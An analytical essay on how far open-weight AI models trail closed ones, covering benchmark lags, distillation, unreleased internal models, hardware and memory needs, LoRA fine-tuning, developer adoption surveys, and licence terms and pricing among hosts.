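Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions, and Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. CAISI's result is consistent with this. It used nine tests, including two that developers could not have trained on, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was only five months behind. The two institutes tested different subjects, so unpublished questions may explain only part of the difference.

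Developers also run many of the tests themselves, including most of those in Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models, and can choose the settings and report the results that suit them. Independent testing doesn't always make open-weight models look worse, though. Tom's Hardware reports that the company vals.ai ran every model with the same software in a test of work in a computer terminal, and GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which had come out two months earlier. AISI, which made no special effort to find the best settings for open-weight models, thinks it probably understated their ability slightly.

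A single figure also leaves out large differences between kinds of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 ranked first at building websites in blind votes by developers. On terminal work it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead on professional tasks, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. The widest gap was on a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

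A web designer may have nothing to gain from a closed model, while a law firm with very long case files may find the best open-weight model inadequate. Open-weight models also trail in cyber skills. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in this area when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI also compared Kimi K3's cyber skills with those of American models, but called the comparison preliminary because K3's score came from a single test with 41 tasks.

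Most of these estimates also describe large models running on powerful servers. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below. People who run models on their own machines are therefore further behind than those estimates indicate.

### What a steady lag means under exponential growth

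If an ability doubles at regular intervals, a lag in months corresponds to a fixed ratio between the best closed and open-weight models. Suppose the closed leader can now handle tasks of length *H*, and this length doubles every *D* months. With a lag of *L* months, the best open-weight model can handle what the closed leader could handle *L* months ago, which is *H* ÷ 2^(*L* ÷ *D*). The ratio between them is therefore:

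closed task length ÷ open task length = 2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

Mozilla estimates that released models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as released models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If neither the lag nor the doubling time changes, as the table assumes, this ratio stays the same while the difference in hours grows. The table starts from a task length of 12 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

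| Months from the start | Closed model | Open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 5.5 | 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 11 | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.4 hours |

Someone who wants help with six-hour tasks gets it from a released model 4.4 months later than from a leading closed one. The growing difference after that doesn't matter to them, though it matters much more to companies that compete on the longest projects their AI can finish.

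In Mozilla's own data, however, the lag is shrinking. The task length of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, similarly expects Chinese developers to draw level with the leading American labs by the end of 2026 or in 2027 if the current pace continues, according to NDTV Profit's *China To Overtake US In AI Faster Than Expected?*.

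Past trends in the gap have not lasted. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites Mozilla's July edition, which reports that the average gap on leading tests fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to nearly zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. The gap then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models pulled ahead. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag also rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that the gap is smaller than ever.

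Over a longer period, the lag seems to have shortened. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap in AISI's cyber results also narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, but AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

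### What keeps the lag short

The lag would probably be longer if it depended only on hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so that difference amounts to about a year and a half of growth. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, but even if it is far off, K2.5 would still be closer to GPT-5 in ability than in training compute.

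Published methods and falling training costs partly explain how released models catch up with closed ones. Developers of open models also learn from closed releases. OpenAI did not publish the training method behind o1-preview, its first reasoning model, but anyone could see that long written reasoning improved the answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Staff also take their tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. The effect on the lag is hard to measure, because labs don't publish what each recruit contributed.

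### Distillation

A lab can also learn from a competitor's finished model through distillation, which means training its own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher's output includes its reasoning, the student can learn from the steps as well as the result. This costs much less than finding good solutions by trial and error, because the teacher's owner has already done that search.

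Distillation from an open-weight model is often legal and welcome, as it was when Hugging Face used R1 for its Open-R1 project. Closed labs generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, but the answers they sell can still serve as training data. Distillation can therefore spread abilities from labs that publish nothing about their methods.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and outsiders cannot check its records of how customers used Claude. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and argues that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support this. That seems like thin evidence, since Moonshot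 might have focused on other things.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. In his August essay, Mark Zuckerberg asked the government to protect it, and AI companies have themselves trained on text whose authors never agreed to it. For broad access, it matters more how much the lag would grow if closed labs prevented distillation. Labs that depend on it would fall further behind than those that mostly use published methods and their own experiments, and the public evidence doesn't show which group Moonshot or DeepSeek belongs to.

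Distillation also causes a delay, because the student's developer must wait for access to the teacher, then collect its answers, train a model on them and test it. A lab that relied entirely on this method would always be some months behind, and it could learn nothing from a model that its owner kept internal.

### Models that labs use before release

All of these lags start on the day a closed model becomes available to the public, but the lab's own staff can use it before then. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI says that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index leaves out models without enough public test results.

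On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI acknowledged that the results without such proofs could contain errors. OpenAI had also used the model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It had therefore been using the model for at least several weeks while outsiders could neither download it nor pay for access.

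In November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a way of protecting data that experts expect to withstand quantum computers. In a statement quoted in Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, Anthropic said the results "were found using unreleased Claude models". It had already shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government.

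In both cases the public got the results of a model's work without access to the model. Neither case shows how long labs normally use a model before releasing it, or whether the unreleased models were equally far ahead in other subjects. The next table therefore uses invented periods of internal use. It adds each period to Mozilla's 4.4 months and applies the same formula, first with Mozilla's doubling time for closed models and then with a faster one.

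| Internal use before release | Total lag | Ratio if ability doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 5.4 months | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 7.4 months | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 10.4 months | 3.7 | 11.1 |

Labs that release weights use their models internally too. If Moonshot's staff have a model for two months before publishing it, their lag behind OpenAI's staff is two months shorter than the table shows. The table's figures apply to people outside both companies, who have to wait for the weights to be released.

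Internal use would matter most if AI began to speed up AI research considerably. A lab could then use its unreleased model to write code, run experiments and improve the next model, while its competitors worked with weaker ones. Suppose a lab starts with a ratio of 2.5 and its new models help it double their ability every three months, while open-weight developers still take 5.5 months. After a year the ratio would be about nine, and the lag in months would also have grown.

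This may overstate the danger. Competitors could speed up their research with open-weight models or, where the terms allow, with closed models already on sale. Experiments also need chips, which may limit progress however good the AI researchers are. The gains from current agents can also be small. For example, Prime Intellect's agents improved the record in the GPT-2 contest by 2%.

If research does speed up, however, publishing weights sooner would solve only part of the problem. A lab could cut the usual 4.4-month lag to zero by releasing its best model's weights the day the model goes on sale. But if it had already used the model internally for three months, and the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every three months, its researchers could by then have a newer model that handled tasks twice as long.

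## Running and adapting a downloaded model

When a lab publishes a model's weights, few people own a computer that can run them. The files for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Downloading them takes about a day and a half at 100 megabits a second, and about two weeks at 10. The user then needs chips with enough memory, software that supports the model's design, and somebody to keep the service working. People can instead pay a hosting company to run the model.

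### How much memory the weights take

A computer runs a model quickly only if it can hold all the weights in fast memory close to its processors. The amount depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, halves or quarters the memory they need but can make the model less accurate. The last column below shows how many accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) with 80 GB of memory each are needed to hold the 4-bit weights.

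| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 |

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, confirms that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. The files are about 11% larger than 2.8 trillion 4-bit weights would be. K3's number format adds a scaling factor for every block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight, and Moonshot presumably stored some parts of the model at higher precision. Holding the actual files takes 20 accelerators.

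Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, while SemiAnalysis cites 753 billion in the published files. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 372 GB by the first count and about 5 GB more by the second. Z.ai publishes 16-bit and 8-bit versions, so anyone who wants a 4-bit version would have to round the weights further or find a copy that someone else has rounded.

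A working service also needs memory for its users' conversations. The model stores intermediate results for all the text in a conversation to avoid recomputing them for every new word, so longer conversations take more memory. Hugging Face's catalogue for Dell hardware lists a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips for *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the 8-bit version. The chips have 1,128 GB of memory in total, about a third of which is free after the weights are loaded.

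K3 is harder to run. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. This is far more than the minimum needed to hold the weights. Volunteers have compressed the model to run on fewer chips. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts, the groups of weights that make up most of the model, at 2.5 bits per weight and fits on a single server with eight H200s. It can take in about 700,000 tokens of text at a time, compared with the original's million.

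People who use a rounded copy of a model cannot assume that it works as well as the original. Moonshot rounded K3's weights during the later stages of training, so the model could adjust to the loss of precision, whereas outsiders usually round a finished model. *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of the r/LocalLLaMA forum, describes volunteers who often published 4-bit and 8-bit copies without a standard quality test. Other members then pooled measurements to find out how much each level of rounding reduced quality.

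### Mixture-of-experts models

K3 and GLM-5.2 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, whereas an ordinary model uses all of them. Most of the weights belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of these for each token. K3 has 896 experts in a typical layer. The router selects 16 for each token, and two more process every token. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or just under 4%, and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion, or about 5%.

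K3 needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 208 billion per token, while an ordinary model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion. The design doesn't save memory in the same way, because the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. A company with thousands of customers benefits greatly from the design because it can spread the cost of the memory across them. A single user needs memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters, even though the model uses only 104 billion for each token.

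### Why a shared server is cheaper

To produce a token, the chips must read the active weights from memory, which for K3 is at least 52 GB (104 billion weights at half a byte each), even for a single user. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than their memory can supply weights, so with one user the processors are idle most of the time. A busy server reads each set of weights once and applies it to many users' tokens at the same time.

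Mixture-of-experts models need particularly many users for this to work. If K3's router spread its choices evenly, each expert would receive one token in every 56 (896 ÷ 16). A server handling 56 people at once would then average one token per expert, so it would save little on reading the experts. Most of the reading would serve several people only with hundreds or thousands of simultaneous users, which an office of 50 will seldom have.

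By a rough calculation, running K3 privately costs more per token than using Moonshot's service unless the servers are heavily used. Three servers with eight 80 GB chips each have 1,920 GB of memory, enough for K3's files and some conversations. At $3 per chip per hour, the rate that the nanochat project quotes for Nvidia's H100, they cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 a year. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. To match that price, ignoring what Moonshot charges for reading the user's text, the private servers would have to produce 4.8 million tokens an hour, or about 1,300 a second, continuously. If one person used them alone at an assumed 50 tokens a second, each million tokens would cost $400.

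Members of r/LocalLLaMA have made similar comparisons and reached opposite answers. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, while the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself compared with using OpenAI's models. The two results are compatible because the first left out the cost of the hardware and involved a batch of work large enough to keep the machine busy, which is when a private machine is most economical.

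### What fits on a graphics card or a phone

A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and, by Epoch AI's figures, cost under $2,500. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on such a card matched what the leading models could do 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer.

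Later results fit this range. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 on its medium setting, about eight months after GPT-5 came out. In August, Qwen3.5 27B's successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52 on the company's index, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters, scored one point higher. Kimi K3 scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

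In August, Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on one gaming card, scored eight points below K3 and perhaps 11 below the best closed model. Mozilla gives a much larger gap of 23 points for models on a single chip, possibly because its comparison did not include Qwen 3.8 27B. The model also needs a lot of computation to reach its score. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* describes it as notably slow, with an average of almost 29 minutes per task. The same page now gives it a score of 20, down from 52, presumably because the index was revised and not because the model got worse.

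Phones can run much smaller models. One example in Epoch AI's data is Hunyuan-4B, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025. Stored at 4 bits each, its 4.2 billion parameters take up about 2.1 GB, which many phones can hold. Free apps such as PocketPal let people chat with such models offline.

| Model | Released | Difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro) |
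|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-4B | August 2025 | 61% | 52% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | September 2024 | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% | 87% |

The phone-sized model did as well on the science questions as a closed model from 11 months earlier, but scored 22 points lower than that model on the broader test. One likely reason for the gap is that a small model has less room to store facts, though Tencent may also have trained it with tests like the science questions in mind. Rounding the weights to 4 bits for a phone could lower both scores.

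### Fine-tuning with LoRA

A user who has the weights can also change them. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer also stores the latest correction to each weight and a record of earlier ones. With a common method, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model.

Researchers at Microsoft introduced a cheaper method in 2021 called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additional numbers. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For each matrix *W* that the user wants to change, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

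new matrix = *W* + *B* × *A*

A grid with four rows and four columns has 16 weights. LoRA can learn one column of four numbers and one row of four. Multiplying them gives a four-by-four grid of changes, so eight learned numbers adjust 16 weights. The changes can't all be independent, because every row in the grid of changes is a multiple of the same row. Users can loosen this limit by having LoRA learn more column-and-row pairs. The number of pairs is the rank, *r*, and a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns needs *r* × (*m* + *n*) learned numbers.

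The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A square matrix 7,168 wide, the internal width of Kimi K3, has about 51.4 million weights. At rank 8, LoRA learns 8 × (7,168 + 7,168) = 114,688 numbers, about 0.2% as many. That many is enough for many purposes because a trained model already has most of the abilities it needs and usually requires only a fairly simple adjustment.

Suppose LoRA adds 135 million numbers to the 27-billion-parameter model, or 0.5% of the original. At 16 bytes each, they need about 2 GB, and the frozen weights take 13.5 GB at 4 bits. With some working memory for the training text, the job can fit on a gaming graphics card. The result is a small file that people can share, but it works only with the original model. The largest models are still hard to adapt this way because the computer has to hold all the frozen weights, which take 1.56 TB for K3.

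### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Fine-tuning works well for changing a model's behavior, such as its tone, the format of its answers, or its handling of a profession's vocabulary and routine tasks. It can also weaken the safeguards the developer built in, which many r/LocalLLaMA members regard as an advantage. Some of them use "uncensored" versions to write horror stories.

Further training can also make a model much more capable. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the score on the August index rose from 53 to 60, level with Kimi K3. But Z.ai had its own training system, data and experienced staff. Outsiders can use the reinforcement learning software that Z.ai publishes, but they would still need the hardware and a good set of problems to train on.

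Teaching a model a new language is harder than changing its style. Before a model reads a text, its tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed list, which has about 160,000 entries for K3. A sentence in a language that was rare in the developer's data usually splits into more, shorter tokens, so it takes more computation to process and leaves less room for other text in the model's input. A user can add tokens to the list but must then train the model to use them, and a small LoRA file may not be enough if the model has seen little of the language. Few groups can afford further training on the scale of Apertus 1.5.

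The original developer makes other choices before the user downloads anything, such as how many layers and experts the model has and what data to train it on. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own records, but it can't check whether the medical texts in the original training data were out of date unless the developer published that data. The developer also chooses how long to train the model, and the extra training that OLMo-1B received made it harder to adapt.

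### How developers use open models

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, by the research company SlashData, reports on a May 2026 survey run with Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These figures don't show how many developers run models themselves, since someone can use an open model through a hosting company.

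Of the developers who used open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. The difference came mainly from large organisations. At businesses with up to 50 employees, the rates were almost equal, at 53% for open models and 54% for closed ones, but at companies with more than 1,000 employees they were 57% and 73%.

SlashData concludes that the problem lies in the tools around the models. It argues that large companies would have overcome a lack of money or expertise, as they evidently have with closed models. Mozilla offers some support for this. Developers who had given up on open models named operational difficulties more often than those who still used them, but cost and compliance came up about equally often in the two groups. Other explanations are possible. Large companies may prefer a supplier that provides security certificates and accepts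 responsibility for failures. Some may also test ideas on an open model and then buy a closed one for the final product, and half of the developers had both to choose from.

Mozilla publishes the obstacles by region. The table shows five of its eight regions.

| Obstacle | North America | Western Europe and Israel | Greater China | South Asia | South America | All regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
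| High infrastructure or computing costs | 26% | 25% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 27% | 20% | 18% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
| Complexity of deployment or scaling | 24% | 27% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 16% | 17% | 21% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 15% | 18% | 13% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| No major challenges | 21% | 9% | 16% | 5% | 4% | 12% |

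Model performance is among the least common complaints, as SlashData stresses, but it is only ten points below the most common one, cost. The high ranking of cost is also slightly at odds with the view that companies cannot solve these problems by spending more.

Firms that use open models often choose them for undemanding work. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes a founder who compares using the most advanced models for every task to "chartering a jet to cross the street". The head of DevRev, which makes customer support software, told him that open-weight models were almost as accurate as the leading closed ones on business tasks. DevRev designed the test behind this claim, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, but the difference is likely to be small for routine tasks such as customer support.

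Individuals who run models at home have somewhat different reasons. *Open AI in the Wild* analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to January 2025. Members valued models that nobody could change without telling them, because unannounced updates to commercial services had broken their work. They also wanted to keep data private, and one used a local model in therapy to protect patients. Once they had paid for the hardware, they could experiment without usage fees. People were put off by difficult installation, which one member called "a usability nightmare", and by weaker performance, particularly in languages other than English. Both may have improved since early 2025. The forum attracts people who enjoy this kind of work, so ordinary users probably find local models harder to use.

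### Poorer countries and small languages

Open models should matter most to people who can't afford closed ones or whom companies have little reason to serve, but there is little good evidence on how they use them. Mozilla's regional table has no column for Africa. The poorest regions it covers are South Asia and South America, where developers were much less likely than those in North America to report no major challenges. South Asian developers most often named security and compliance as challenges, followed by a lack of specialised support.

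South Asian respondents mentioned cost only slightly more often than North Americans did, and with fewer than 200 of them, the difference is too small to be meaningful. This doesn't show that cost is unimportant in poorer countries, because the survey covered only people already building applications with AI and left out anyone who couldn't afford to start. A $2,500 graphics card costs more than many people in the poorest countries earn in a year, and a large download can take weeks on a slow connection.

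Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand as an example of people who built what they needed. It has been making speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, which he says has almost no commercial market, though Google Translate has offered it for years. Unlike a Google customer, the broadcaster has control, and it works under a licence written to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. The project is therefore open only in a limited sense. If it published all its recordings, any company could train on them, and the communities would lose their say over how others use their voices.

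His other example comes from East Africa, where farmers photograph a cassava leaf and a model on the phone identifies the disease. The model works without a signal, so farmers can use it in many fields where an online service would be no help. A model that sorts photographs of leaves can be far smaller than one that holds a conversation, and the farmers already own the phones. Most of the effort in such a project probably goes into collecting and labelling the photographs, which a lab would not supply by releasing a language model.

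Krikorian uses both cases to argue for open AI, and he doesn't compare either model with a commercial one. The Swiss work on Romansh, which used blind ratings, is better evidence that a local effort can beat larger developers, but Switzerland is a rich country with a public supercomputer.

### What a person, a firm and a state can run

Someone with a good gaming graphics card can run a model that is perhaps a year behind the best, adapt it with LoRA and keep every conversation private. Someone without one can still run a model small enough for a phone or pay a host to run a larger one. Most people who want to use K3 will have to pay a host. They will depend on that company much as they would on the owner of a closed model, except that they can switch to another company that runs the same weights.

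A medium-sized firm can do much more. Eight H100 chips can hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with 268 GB of memory left for conversations, and renting them at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year. That expense makes sense if the firm has confidential data or a steady flow of work. A firm with only occasional work will usually pay less for a hosted service, or it can run a 27-billion-parameter model on a single card for routine jobs.

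Renting the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3 would cost around $1.7 million a year at the same rate, which nearly any government could afford. A government could serve its ministries and public agencies this way without building a data centre as large as those used to train the leading models, though serving the whole population would require many more chips. The location of the chips matters as much as their price. Mozilla reports that 47 countries now restrict the processing of critical work abroad. A government that owns a few racks of chips can keep running K3 after a dispute with Moonshot or with China. If it rents them from a foreign cloud company, that company can cut off the service and leave the government with the weights but no machine to run them on.

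## Who earns from an open release

Most people who use a large open-weight model pay a host to run it, even though the weights are free. The price depends on how many companies can offer the same model and on what they must buy from others.

### Competition among hosts

A closed model has few sellers, so its owner can charge well above the cost of running it as long as customers can't find a good substitute. Any company with suitable chips can offer an open-weight model, unless the licence forbids it. These companies can undercut one another, which in theory pushes the price down close to the running cost. Users then keep most of the money that a closed lab would have taken as profit.

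They may have to share that gain with the sellers of complements, products such as chips or cloud services that sell better when another product is cheap or free. A cheaper model attracts more use, so hosts need more chips. If chips are scarce, hosts bid up chip prices, and the price of using the model goes back up.

The next table uses invented numbers. A firm would pay at most $10 to have a model process a batch of documents, and the computing costs $4 when chips are plentiful.

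| | Price | Firm's gain | Lab's profit | Paid to chip and cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model without a good substitute | $10 | $0 | $6 | $4 |
| Open-weight model, plentiful chips | $4 | $6 | $0 | $4 |
| Open-weight model, scarce chips | $7 | $3 | $0 | $7 |

When chips are scarce, the firm and the suppliers split the $6 that the closed lab would have earned.

Shortages of this kind have happened. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's supply of computing tightened soon after it released Kimi K2.5, and that some business customers offered spending commitments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla counts as the first list-price increase by a developer of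 open models. A chip shortage would explain the increase, but it would also make sense if DeepSeek had originally priced below cost to win customers.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, benefits from open models whoever makes them. Fortune (2026) notes that a strong open ecosystem gives customers more options outside the closed labs and ties more of the market to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has also invested tens of billions of dollars in its own open models. Other hardware makers can gain too. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends the free model to owners of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, and anyone who buys one to run the model pays Apple.

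Usage data is another complement. A company that runs a model can learn what customers ask for and where the model fails, and use this to improve its next product. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that when Meta lets people download a model, it gives up telemetry, the records of how they use it.

### A price comparison

Outlook Business reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3's performance comparable to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, particularly on tasks with many steps. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of K3's output. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists Opus 4.8's price that month as $25.

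A software company that needs a billion output tokens a month would pay $15,000 for K3 and $25,000 for Opus 4.8, not counting input charges. K3 would save it $10,000, or 40%, but only if both models used about the same number of tokens for the same work. Reasoning models vary a lot in how much they write before answering, and if K3 needed 1.67 billion tokens to do what Opus 4.8 does with a billion, the two bills would be equal.

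The choice of closed model also makes a large difference. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, and Mozilla puts K3 two index points behind it at 30% of the price.

K3's price didn't fall as the theory predicts, at least at first. When Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Most charged exactly what Moonshot did. They had had little time to compete, and their costs may have been close to Moonshot's price. The licence also gave them a reason not to charge less.

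### Licences that reserve revenue

Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had few conditions. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models (a "Model as a Service" business) must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months.

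The threshold applies to a company's total revenue, including revenue from other products. The newsletter Interconnected calls it "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. A manufacturer that runs K3 on its own servers for its own staff isn't selling access to a model, so this clause doesn't affect it, whatever its size.

Moonshot has used the clause to ask for a share of hosts' income. According to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, it proposed 30% to the companies behind Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. Outlook Business reports that it has signed similar agreements with smaller platforms. A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can break even:

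lowest price = running cost ÷ (1 − revenue share)

If running K3 costs a host $7 per million tokens, the host could break even by charging $7 without a revenue share, but with a 30% share it would need to charge $10. Competition can still drive prices down, but only to $10, which is 43% above the running cost.

Meta set a similar condition on Muse Spark Open. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains that a business whose corporate group has more than $20 million in annual revenue must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before selling access to the model. DeepSeek's permissive licence has no such limit, so any host can sell access to its models and keep all the proceeds. Meta also released the smaller Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which Futurum Group sees as aimed at computer makers and software firms that won't build a product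 on conditional terms.

These conditions make hosted access more expensive, but they also help labs pay for the next model, a problem that has led several to stop publishing. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by early March 2026, when its newest model was K2.5, which outsiders could already download. A lab that can earn money from copies on other companies' servers has more reason to keep releasing weights. For users, a 30% share on a model they can download is probably better than no weights at all, though a permissive licence would be better still if somebody else paid for the training.

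### The argument that openness entrenches large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known economic criticism of open AI, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, in the journal Nature in 2024. They accept that open releases let people inspect, reuse and extend models, but dispute that this spreads power. Building and running a large model takes computing power, data, software tools and human labour, including labelling examples and rating answers. A few companies control most of these resources. Outsiders who build on an open model still have to buy from those companies, and may improve the companies' products for free.

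They draw on the history of software to support this:

- IBM spent heavily on Linux, a free operating system, around 2000. It sold computers and services, so it gained from a free alternative to Microsoft's Windows.
- Google let phone makers use its Android operating system for free, but they had to accept its terms to include its app store. Android became the most widely used phone system, and Google earned money from search and apps.
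- MongoDB gave away its database software, and cloud companies then sold hosted versions of it. In 2018, MongoDB changed its licence to restrict this.
- Meta developed PyTorch, free software that many researchers use to build AI models. Because outsiders work with the same tools as Meta's engineers, Meta can adopt their improvements easily.

MongoDB's experience is the closest to Moonshot's. Both companies made something that large cloud providers could sell without paying for its development, and both changed their terms in response. Android is a better example of how a company can dominate a market with code that anyone may copy, by controlling the services people want along with it.

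This argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on high prices. An open model can save its users money and still send more business to Nvidia and the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. Its weakness is that it takes little account of what would have happened if weights had stayed private. Closed models run on the same chips and in the same data centres, so those suppliers would be no weaker, and closed labs would face less competition. DeepSeek and Moonshot have become serious competitors since the paper came out, which suggests that openness also strengthens companies that weren't already large, although both still depend on scarce chips.

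### Whether open models hold down closed labs' prices

Mozilla finds that the cheapest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Open models contributed, but so did better chips, more efficient methods and competition among closed labs. Meta, which can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, priced Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, well below its rivals in July 2026. *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's view that the rivals' prices had "very high margins".

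The price of the best models has changed much less. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the standard GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 in 2026. Buyers get far more for their money, but a lab with a clear lead can still charge a high price. Open models seem to limit a lab's prices mainly after others have matched its model, which usually happens within months.

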